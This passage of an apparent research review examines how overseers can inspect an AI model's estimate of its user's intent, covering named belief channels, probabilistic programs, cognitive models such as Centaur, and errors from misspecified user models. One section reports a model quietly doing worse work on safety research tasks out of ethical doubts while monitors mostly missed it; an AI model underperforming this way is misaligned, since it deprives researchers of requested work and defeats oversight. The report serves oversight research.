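A model's reasoning is better evidence when the model depends on it. When Zhong and colleagues stated outright that the user worked on AI alignment, models mentioned this more often. Switching reasoning off considerably reduced the statement's effect on their behaviour, but reduced the effect of a recognised name much less. An overseer can therefore learn more from a model's reasoning when the model has to work through a complicated request than when it makes a snap judgment. This advantage is shrinking, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

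### A network with named beliefs and desires

Instead of searching a finished network for an intent estimate, developers can build a place for one into its design. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did this for simulated pedestrians. Each walker has fixed preferences among 24 places, such as places to eat or attend class, and may wrongly believe that up to five of them are closed. The network predicts where a walker is heading:

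1. From ten earlier trips, it estimates how much the walker likes each place.
2. From those trips and five recent ones, it estimates which places the walker believes are open. Someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it has closed.
3. The last part of the network receives these 48 numbers and a summary of the current path, and gives each place a probability of being the destination.

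During training, the simulator supplied the walkers' true preferences and beliefs. Records of real people's movements don't contain these, so the method would need a substitute outside a simulation.

Doering and colleagues compared this network with two that had no such restriction. One had the same training on beliefs and desires, but its last part could use any information from the earlier layers. They also tested a version of inverse planning that uses a Boltzmann formula. The table shows how often each method picked the right destination for familiar walkers whose patterns of false belief were absent from training.

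| Method | After half the path | After the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | 34.0% | 94.4% |
| Network with named channels | 34.4% | 51.9% |
| Unrestricted network, same training | 28.5% | 43.6% |
| Unrestricted network, trained on destinations only | 26.3% | 41.3% |

The network that had to base its prediction on a few readable numbers was about eight points more accurate than the matched network, although one might expect that constraint to reduce accuracy. Inverse planning did far better once the whole path was visible, because it assumes that people take nearly the shortest route, and the simulator generated only such routes.

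The named channels are useful to an overseer only if they control the prediction, so Doering and colleagues edited them to test this. When they replaced a walker's inferred desires halfway along the path with a desire for one category of place, the predicted probability of that category rose by 33 to 34 percentage points on average. Subtler replacements, made by averaging the network's own estimates for each category, raised it by about 14 or 15 points.

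Editing beliefs had little effect on the network's predictions. When Doering and colleagues marked a walker's true destination as closed, the probability the network gave it fell by 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones. It should have dropped to zero, because nobody in the simulation sets off for a place they believe is closed. The edit could have so little effect because the network's last stage also receives an unlabeled summary of the current path. A version trained without the belief channel stayed within one point of the full network's accuracy on the standard tests.

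The network's belief estimates were also often wrong. It classified 76 per cent of beliefs correctly, but always answering "open" would have scored at least 79 per cent, because no walker believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed. The network did find some false beliefs, which always answering "open" would not have done, but it missed or misplaced many. An overseer who trusted the label "believes the café is closed" would have relied on a number that was often wrong and hardly influenced the prediction.

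### The four checks applied

A probabilistic program makes all four checks possible, at least for a small and well-defined task. The alternatives each allow some of them:

| Source of the estimate | What is assumed? | What is concluded? | Why? | Does the assistant act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic program | written in the code | a probability for each listed goal | multiply the logged terms | recalculate the choice |
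| Activations | hidden | scores or text, sometimes wrong | traced only in contrived cases | steer, with side effects |
| Written profile | hidden | sentences, some with confidence scores | evidence may be listed, but not how it led to the sentence | change the profile and compare behaviour |
| Visible reasoning | mentioned at times | stated at times | stated reasons may be incomplete or false | compare with behaviour |
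| Named channels | the list of beliefs and desires | a number for each | hidden in the network | edit the channel |

An overseer can often find out what a learned assistant has concluded about its user's intent, and can run experiments to see whether that conclusion affects what the assistant does. The claim that learned assistants offer no inspectable intent estimate is therefore too strong. The assumptions and reasons behind the conclusion are much harder to discover. An overseer might learn from a decoder that an assistant takes its user for a beginner, but be unable to find out how much evidence would change that estimate, or what else the assistant would conclude from the same evidence about another user. In the file-copying program, both answers follow from the costs and the prior. The network with named channels and MindZero both give readable estimates, but an overseer can't read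 the calculations that produce them.

The fourth check also gives a weaker result for a learned network. Steering can show that one estimate influences the assistant, but undiscovered estimates may influence it too. Doering and colleagues' network had an unlabelled route for such influence, and they knew about it only because they had designed the network. In CLIPS, an overseer can read the formula for choosing an action and see that it uses only the goal probabilities and the costs.

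What an overseer can learn also depends on who they are. Anyone can read a profile, but probes and decoders need access to a model's activations, and the developers of the most capable models rarely give outsiders that access. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools for inspecting and editing the internal workings of AI models, and finds that most are for expert auditors and few for ordinary users.

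### Understanding a request and serving it

All of this concerns what an assistant has worked out about its user. An assistant can get that right and still do something else.

In Kwon's small-scale experiments, the activations of all six models contained information about whether the sender wanted praise or criticism. Three of the models still offered unrequested feedback in 35 to 43 per cent of their replies to people who wanted praise, and the other three did so in 7 to 18 per cent. In one model, a probe could detect the sender's wish several layers before that information began to affect the reply. When Kwon steered the three models with the higher rates in the right direction, they respected the wish in 85 to 98 per cent of replies. However, steering at that strength could also make a model withhold criticism that someone had explicitly asked for, so it isn't a safe repair.

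Those models were small, and the larger ones in the sample mostly respected the sender's wish. A more capable model can fall short for a different reason. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as research on making models more capable. The model could evidently have done more, and the researchers had stated what they wanted in the instructions. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

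An overseer who could read the model's estimate of the user's intent perfectly would have found nothing wrong with it. "The user wants this experiment to work" was true, and the model held back anyway. The overseer would have needed to know what the model itself was pursuing, which researchers can also probe for. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate small mazes and read its planned moves from its activations. Its actions broadly fitted those plans, but when they put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Even an agent with a single stated goal could therefore be drawn towards something else.

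CLIPS leaves less room for this, because a short formula picks each action and the robot has no other aims. But this protection covers only the actions that the formula picks. Suppose a probabilistic program infers that the user wants a working experiment and then passes the job to a language model. The overseer can confirm that the program chose the right job, but the language model may still do it badly on purpose, so someone has to check the work too.

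Probabilistic programs may also be useful there as descriptions of experiments on the assistant. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, sets out Transluce's plan to write questions about an AI model as short Python programs that run experiments on it. For OpenAI's problem, such a program could draw a type of task at random, present examples of it to the model under both descriptions and record the difference in quality. Running the program in reverse would mean inferring which types of task probably lead to a large difference. Transluce intends to train a model to answer such questions, and an overseer could then check its answers by running the program forwards on the suggested tasks. The overseer would need neither a written model of the user nor a way to interpret activations.

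## How well do explicit cognitive models predict real people?

A readable user model helps an overseer only if users behave roughly as it describes. Much of the favourable evidence, including CLIPS's close match with human raters, shows only that inverse-planning programs infer a stranger's goals much as human observers do. An assistant needs a program that predicts what people with a given goal will do, and observers can be wrong about that.

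Suppose 100 people each copy a file, 60 of them to send it to a colleague and 40 to make a backup. Onlookers who see only the copying might say, with 89 per cent confidence, that each person is making a backup. The file-copying program gives the same probability, so it matches the onlookers' judgments but is wrong about the 60 people who were sending the file. Researchers would discover the error only if they asked the people who copied the files.

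Agreement with onlookers still has some value because people often act so that others will understand them. Someone who asks for "the red key," for example, expects the assistant to interpret the request as a person would. But most of what users do at a computer isn't meant for an audience.

### Onlookers at a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze and told them it was an alien heading for one of three goals. Every animation paused partway, and the viewer picked the most likely goal and rated the others against it. The 99 animations varied the path, the position of one goal and the shape of a wall.

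Some walls had a gap that offered a shortcut to goal B. When the dot went around such a wall, people thought B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. An inverse-planning program reaches the same conclusion by comparing route lengths.

Baker and colleagues compared four models of what onlookers assume:

- The dot has one goal and keeps it, so any detour is noise.
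- The dot may change its goal after any step.
- The dot may visit another place on the way to its goal.
- The dot is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, and earlier steps don't matter.

The model with changing goals matched people's ratings best, with β at 2 and a 25 per cent chance that the goal changes after each step. Onlookers apparently allow for people changing their minds. The file-copying program doesn't include changes of goal, so it would treat a user who decides halfway through to free some space as acting erratically.

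*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also models false beliefs. In its main example, a student leaves an office and sees a Korean food truck. The student walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Onlookers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

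The program assumes the student sees only what is in view, updates their beliefs and takes an efficient route to the best food they expect to find. Sixteen people rated the student's desires and beliefs in scenarios like this. The table shows how closely the ratings from the program and from three simpler models correlated with people's ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.91 | 0.78 |
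| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full program was the only one that did well on both. Its 0.91 correlation for desires came almost entirely from differences between seven types of scenario, such as "checks behind the building and comes back", rather than from small differences in the map. People's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type, and when Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the correlation dropped to 0.07.

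In a second experiment, people saw only the walker's path and had to infer where three hidden food carts stood. The researchers had not developed the program for this task, yet its answers correlated at 0.91 with people's, compared with 0.46 to 0.63 for the simpler models.

Both studies examine only onlookers. The researchers designed the paths, so there were no real walkers whose desires could be compared with the onlookers' judgments.

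### Mistakes and gambles

Real users also make mistakes. In MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, Zhi-Xuan warns that a system might see people fail to reach a goal and infer that they never wanted it. The program by Evans and colleagues covers temptation and false beliefs, and SIPS covers plans that stop too early. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) also modeled people who confuse their goal with a similar one and people who carry out a step wrongly. Their program explained onlookers' judgments better than the alternatives in both the gem maze and a block-stacking task.

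So researchers have mostly tested even the models of mistakes against onlookers' judgments. The closest they have come to testing on people pursuing goals is the trial of SIPS with five players. MIT CSAIL notes that the work covered only fairly small planning problems with fixed sets of goals.

Psychologists and economists have far more data on how people choose between gambles. A typical question offers 4 points with a probability of 80 per cent, or 3 points for certain. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, so a Boltzmann program that counts points predicts that people will choose it with probability 0.55 at β = 1. But when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked a version of this question in the 1970s, with thousands of Israeli pounds at stake, 80 per cent of people took the sure amount. No value of β can reproduce that result, because lowering β moves the prediction towards an even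 split and raising it increases the predicted probability of choosing the gamble.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory fixes this by changing what the simulated person counts. Large amounts feel worth slightly less than their face value, and people treat a high probability as lower than it is. With the parameters that the two published in 1992, an 80 per cent chance counts as 61 per cent:

value of the gamble = 0.61 × 4^0.88 = 2.06

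value of the sure amount = 3^0.88 = 2.63

At β = 1, the program now gives a probability of 0.64 to choosing the sure amount. It fits people's choices better and is still easy to read, because an overseer has only two more numbers to check.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's answers to almost 10,000 problems of this kind. They wrote the classic theories in a form that a computer could tune, then relaxed the theories' assumptions step by step. With that much data, learned models predicted choices better than any of the classic theories. The researchers also found a more accurate model that keeps much of the classic structure but mixes several versions of it depending on the problem.

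### The charge of fitting after the fact

A good fit is weak evidence for a model if the modeller chose the task, the prior and the choice rule after seeing the data. Critics of Bayesian cognitive science have made this argument for more than a decade.

*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) uses vision as one example of how modellers can adjust their assumptions to fit different results. A prior that favours slow movement explains why faint moving patterns tend to look slower than they are. At high speeds, however, faint patterns can look faster, and a modeller can explain that too by changing the assumptions. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed how researchers use Bayesian models and had not compared those models with any specific alternative.

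Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, also objected to the choice of tasks. People can often tell whether a tower of blocks will fall, which fits a model that simulates physics, but they make systematic errors about other simple physical problems. Someone who reads only about towers will overestimate how well the model predicts people. Goodman, Frank and colleagues defended the models in *Relevant and Robust* (2015), arguing that a probabilistic model can be useful without assuming that people reason perfectly.

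Jones and Love (2011) made a different criticism in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, comparing much Bayesian work to behaviourism, which linked behaviour to the environment and left out the mental processes in between. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The Imaginary Fundamentalists* that Bayesian researchers do study those processes and routinely test rival models against each other.

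In the food-truck study, Baker and colleagues set β to 2.5 because that value best fitted the onlookers' ratings. They also left out 5 of their 78 scenarios because the walker's behaviour was inconsistent with rational agency, but an assistant must also handle users who seem irrational. Still, flexibility alone doesn't explain the results, because the simpler models had a β of their own and fitted worse, and the experiment with hidden carts tested the model on a new kind of question.

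An assistant's developers have to run the test the critics asked for, even if they take no side in the argument about how minds work. This means finalizing the model and then measuring how well it predicts people whose behaviour wasn't used to build it.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), ran this test on an unusually large scale, using 160 psychology experiments in which some 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each experiment as text and trained Llama, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices of 90% of the participants. They then tested the resulting model, Centaur, on the other 10%.

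Its score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the person actually chose. Reversing the logarithm turns the score into a typical probability:

typical probability = exp(−score)

The hand-written cognitive models, which include prospect theory and several models of learning from reward, scored 0.56, which corresponds to a typical probability of 57 per cent. The table also gives the typical probability for Centaur and for Llama without the extra training. The second and third tests used experiments that were not in Centaur's training data.

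| Test | Centaur | Llama | Hand-written models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur beat the hand-written models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its lead of seven points per choice compounds, so at the average margin it would assign a person's actual sequence of 20 choices about 13 times the probability that a hand-written model would. Llama, which had no special training in psychology, predicted choices almost as well as models that specialists had written for each task.

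The last row should worry anyone who plans to write user models by hand. In this experiment people repeatedly chose among three options. Centaur's training data had included choices between two options and among more than three, but not among exactly three. The hand-written model did hardly better than guessing, which would score 33 per cent. In a further test, on logical reasoning, Binz and colleagues did not compare Centaur with a hand-written model, because they could not see how to build one that would carry over from the other experiments.

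### What the critics found

Bowers, who had criticised the Bayesian models in 2012, also criticised Centaur. When he and his colleagues tested it, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reported that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behaviour to the model lacking even the most basic limits of a human mind, and argues that the original tests were not severe enough to expose it.

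Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed Centaur's input on the four tasks where it did best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J", or deleted everything except the person's past choices. Centaur still predicted people better than the hand-written models did on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two tasks when it had only the past choices. If it had followed the instruction to answer "J", its predictions would have been far from what people did.

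Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat their last choice or switch. Centaur did make some use of the context, since it scored best with the original text. Still, an assistant that used such a model could keep predicting a user's old habits after being told that the task had changed.

If the sequence of past choices is enough to predict a person's next choice better than a hand-written model does, the model probably lacks a term for habit. A programmer could add one in a line or two.

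Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur includes no hypotheses about mental mechanisms and would fit almost any data that contain some regularity, including data from imaginary people whose memories improve over time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that researchers who compare only outputs could not tell a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

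Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in its data. That ratio overstates the risk of overfitting, because Binz and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, roughly ten per choice, and left Llama's own unchanged. Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur read every experiment as text, while many participants saw pictures or had time limits. This objection is harder to answer, because nobody has given people the text versions to see whether they would behave the same way.

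A developer who only wants good predictions may not care that Centaur lacks these mechanisms, but an overseer needs them to check what assumptions about people its predictions rely on and why it predicts a particular choice.

### Readable programs that catch up

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a readable model. In the experiment they chose, people picked one of two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product positively. The researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to describe how participants decided. In its description, participants chose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert.

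Written as a program, this rule explained people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In one, the best and worst experts approved of the first product, and everyone except the best expert approved of the second. The participant chose the first product, although it had fewer positive ratings. People were evidently weighing the two considerations together, so the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average.

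The scores below use the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower is better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Rule suggested by DeepSeek-R1 | 181.7 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |
| Weighted average of both considerations | 71.7 |

A model that can be stated in one sentence predicted people's choices as well as one with 70 billion parameters. But the comparison used a single task with fewer than 100 participants, and the researchers revised the rule after studying the choices it had failed to predict, so the objection about fitting after the fact also applies here.

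Castro and colleagues (2025) automated more of the search in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*. A language model proposes short programs that describe how someone learns which option pays best, a computer scores each program on real choices, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. For people, rats and fruit flies, the search found programs that predicted behaviour better than the leading hand-written models and that researchers could still interpret as hypotheses about how the learner works.

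LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, turned to mistakes in a much more open-ended task. Their data came from more than 1,700 people who had tried to solve ARC puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. For each wrong answer, their method works as follows:

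1. Start with a program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. Show a language model the person's wrong answer, and have it propose a few changed lines that might produce that answer.
3. Run each altered program, and keep only those whose output matches the person's grid exactly.

Excluding answers that looked like slips of execution, this worked for 49 per cent of wrong attempts. In one puzzle, the rule was to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which should be red. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead. That simpler rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

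Many errors followed this pattern. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the altered programs were on average 19 per cent shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5 per cent when the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers. About a fifth of the errors that the method reproduced came from rules that fit only some of the examples. On those puzzles, such rules were more likely to fit the first examples than the last, so people seem to settle on a rule that is good enough and stop checking.

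The Boltzmann formula would treat all these answers as noise around the right one. If LeGris and colleagues are right, about half of them have a structure that can be written as a program, which an assistant could use to anticipate where a user will go wrong. A language model's own errors would predict users' mistakes less well. The researchers tested four model configurations, whose success rates on individual puzzles correlated at 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, but at only 0.30 to 0.34 with people's.

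These results call for caution because the search starts from the person's wrong answer, and reproducing a known answer is not the same as predicting it. Also, when the method could reproduce a wrong answer, it typically found two different programs that did so, and sometimes four or more. All of them are readable, but at most one describes what the person did. LeGris and colleagues claim to capture only the rule that someone may have applied at the end, not the thinking that led to the answer.

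### The price of readability

On average, an overseer who insists on a hand-written model loses about seven points of accuracy per choice. The later work suggests that much of this gap comes from patterns nobody had thought to write down. In the product-ratings task, adding one idea to the model closed the gap. Readability and fit therefore conflict less than the first comparison with Centaur implies, at least in experiments with a handful of options.

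A harder problem to fix is that each program covers only one kind of situation. Centaur carried over to a task with a third option without new work, but the hand-written model did not. An assistant that handles dozens of different tasks in a day would need a new program for most of them, and each program would need its own test against real behaviour.

Those tests would also have to check whether an assistant has the right goals on its list and a sensible prior over them, which the laboratory experiments don't show. In most of those experiments, participants and researchers both knew the goal, such as earning points or solving the puzzle, so the results bear only on the likelihood. The results also don't show that the likelihood will suit every user, since Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data come mostly from Western, educated and relatively wealthy populations and contain little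 about individual differences.

Developers could still use the method that improved the rule about product ratings. The assistant would act only on the readable program, while an opaque model like Centaur predicted the same users' behaviour. Wherever the opaque model predicted a user's action that the program had rated as unlikely, an overseer would know that the program had missed a pattern and which sessions to read to find it. Developers would then need to test any correction on users whose sessions had not prompted it.

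## What happens to the intent estimate when the model of the user is wrong?

No model predicts people's actions perfectly, but an assistant can mispredict some of a user's actions and still infer the right goal. Researchers call a user model misspecified when it doesn't match the user's real behaviour, and they disagree about how much a small mismatch can distort the intent estimate.

### A goal that isn't on the list

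If the developer of the file-copying program thinks users are more reliable and raises β from 1 to 2, the program assigns "back up" a probability of 0.98 after one copy, instead of 0.89. An assistant that asks its user until the probability passes 0.9, as in the earlier example, would then go ahead without asking, so overestimating β removes a question whose answer could have corrected the assistant.

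Suppose the user is copying the file into a shared folder for a colleague. Sharing is not among the program's goals, so it still reports 0.89 for "back up". If the developer adds "share" with the same costs as "back up" and makes all three goals equally probable at the start, "back up" and "share" each get 0.47 after one copy, and "free space" gets 0.06. The original 0.89 is the probability of "back up" assuming that the user wants either a backup or free space.

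Without "share" on the list, the assistant could do harm in two ways:

- The user copies a second file. "Back up" rises to 0.98, and the assistant sets up a backup without asking. If it moves the copies from the shared folder to a backup drive, the colleague loses them.
- After the first copy, the assistant asks whether the user wants a backup, and the user says no. If the program treats this answer as certain, "free space" is the only goal left and its probability rises to 1. The assistant may then delete the original file.

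In the second case, an honest answer makes the estimate worse. If "share" had been on the list, its probability after the same "no" would have been 0.89.

More evidence doesn't help either, because Bayes' rule raises the probability of whichever listed goal best predicts the behaviour, even if the true goal is missing. After five copies, the odds of "back up" in the two-goal program are about 33,000 to 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when people don't decide as the model assumes, the inferred preferences are still well defined but may not be the person's own.

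### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

A developer might hope to avoid such errors by assuming less and learning both the user's goals and their biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that data alone cannot do this. Their field is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function scores everything a person might do or bring about, so it does the job of the goals and costs in the file-copying program. A "planner" turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The argument has four steps:

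1. An observer sees only the behaviour, which depends on both the reward function and the planner. Suppose the observer even knows what the person would do in every situation.
2. For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly this behaviour. It can simply ignore the reward function and list what the person does. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.
3. When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Here that means the one with the shortest description as a computer program. But some absurd explanations are among the shortest. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that the only thing they ever want is to do whatever they are doing.
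4. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and is consistently bad at getting it.

If the developer of the file-copying program reverses the sign of every cost and sets β to −1, the Boltzmann formula gives exactly the same probabilities as before. But the program now describes a user who wants to avoid having a backup and tends to choose the worst action for that purpose.

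Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A realistic account would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people disagree about what counts as irrational. The mirror image is a problem even if this conjecture is false.

People still infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these did not come from observation alone. The file-copying program also makes such assumptions when it takes β to be positive and lists goals that people plausibly have. A learned assistant needs them too, so the result is not an argument against writing programs. If anything, it supports having someone read the assumptions, because more data cannot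 correct all of them.

Another reply is to examine the person's reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand with strong cards. She may want the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. An observer could tell which from the steps in her reasoning, but only by knowing what each step refers to. Labels in a program need the same care, because the program behaves identically if a developer renames "back up" to "share". An overseer therefore has to look at the costs as well as the name.

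The assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. If an assistant nags someone until they back up their files every day, they may now want backups, or they may have given in. Their daily behaviour may be the same either way.

### Learning biases with a few assumptions

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a few weaker assumptions are enough. They simulated people walking through small mazes with rewards and penalties. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to random mistakes. They trained a neural network to learn how each kind of person plans, then used it to work out what that kind of person wanted.

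They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes. They also assumed either that they already knew what the person wanted in some mazes or that the person was close to a perfect planner. In the second case, they first trained the network to plan perfectly and then adjusted it to fit the person. The table shows what share of the maximum reward an assistant would get for the person by pursuing the inferred preferences.

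| Simulated person | Fixed model of a near-perfect planner | Learned, with some preferences known | Learned, starting from perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 98.1% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident | 97.5% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Makes random mistakes | 8.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Average of 12 kinds | 71.9% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

The fixed model worked very well when its assumption was right. It also worked very well for overconfident people, perhaps because they still end up at the best reward and so reveal where it is. It failed almost completely when people made random mistakes. The learned models were more dependable but lost about ten points where the fixed model's assumption was right. When the researchers learned planner and preferences together without starting from perfect planning, the average fell to 2.6 per cent, which is the failure Armstrong and Mindermann's argument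 predicts.

Shah and colleagues conclude that assistants need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known human biases. Their method used 8,000 demonstrations in each experiment, which is far more than a single user could provide. None of the demonstrations came from real people.

A known bias can even help an assistant infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole regardless of which reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one they prefer. An assistant can infer the preference from that choice only if its model of the person includes optimism.

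### How much damage can a small error do?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that, when an algorithm has unlimited data, using the wrong β in the Boltzmann formula is the only error that still lets it infer a reward function that correctly ranks every possible way of behaving.

A less demanding aim is to correctly identify only the best way to behave. The Boltzmann model does this for anyone who might take any action but is most likely to take the best one. That includes careless users, but not someone who usually gives in to temptation. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error.

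The result about β is consistent with the file-copying example, where β matters because the costs are fixed. The formula depends only on β multiplied by the cost, so an algorithm that is free to infer any reward function can make up for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards.

Suppose a user wants a backup but acts almost at random, with a β of 0.1. In 100 actions, they will typically copy 39 times, move 35 times and delete 26 times. After these actions, a program with the right β gives "back up" a probability of 0.95. A program with β = 1 gives it less than one in ten million, because each deletion counts against "back up" almost twice as much as each copy counts for it. With a short list of goals and fixed costs, a badly wrong β can therefore make the program infer the wrong goal.

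*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later measured how large the errors can be. It uses a distance between two reward functions that is 0 if both rank all ways of behaving in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 for most pairs. Skalse and Abate proved that an algorithm cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if it is even slightly wrong about either how much people discount future rewards or how actions change the world.

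Their explanation works like this, with invented numbers. Someone can walk home directly or stop at a café on the way, and the stop is worth one point more to them. They count a reward that comes one step later at 0.90 of its value, but the algorithm assumes 0.91. It could infer that reaching the café costs them 909 points and that walking home from there earns them 1,000:

with a discount of 0.91: −909 + 0.91 × 1,000 = 1

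with a discount of 0.90: −909 + 0.90 × 1,000 = −9

The first line explains the person's behaviour perfectly. The second uses the person's real discount and implies that they should avoid the café, which is the opposite of what they want.

A sensible developer would exclude reward functions that assign 1,000 points to a walk home from a café, since nobody values it that much. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their results, provided that the true one remains among them. A short list of goals is one such restriction. It prevents the file-copying program from inferring bizarre preferences, but it also excludes the goal "share".

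Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a similar worst case. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, they can always construct a person who differs only slightly from the model but whose inferred preferences are badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that the algorithm happens to observe, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

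Their second result gives an upper limit on the average error:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error of the human model

The error of the human model measures how far its predictions are from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. Halving it halves the limit. The result depends on two assumptions:

- **A unique answer.** Only one set of preferences fits the data best.
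- **Strong log-concavity.** Roughly, as an outcome becomes more valuable, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The constant c measures how strongly this condition holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

The researchers also tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The ten human players often crashed before reaching the pad because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then moved the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation. As the model improved, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell. Simulated players with biases gave similar results.

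The two groups' results are compatible because they concern different questions. Skalse and Abate let the algorithm infer almost any reward function and want a guarantee that holds in every case, so one counterexample disproves it. Hong and colleagues bound the average error, and in Lunar Lander their algorithm infers only one number. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have more than one best answer. They also point out that a small numerical error can reverse a preference, as when someone values an outcome at 0.01 and the algorithm infers −0.01.

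Hong and colleagues' results are encouraging for a written user model that has the right structure but some slightly wrong numbers. In the file-copying program, changing the penalty for a deletion from 5 to 4 moves the estimate after one copy by less than 0.01. Adding the missing goal, "share", moves it by 0.42, and gradually improving the numbers would never have revealed that this goal was missing.

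*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that developers can never realistically expect to remove every error in a model of the user, except possibly in very narrow domains. General computer work is too broad to qualify, though sorting a few files might be narrow enough.

### Options and information the program gets wrong

A program also has to assume which actions the user could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

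The same error can affect the file-copying program. Suppose the drive is full, so the user can only move or delete files, and they move one. The program should give "back up" a probability of 0.78, because someone who wanted free space would probably have deleted the file. If the program wrongly includes copying as an option, it gives a probability of only 0.52.

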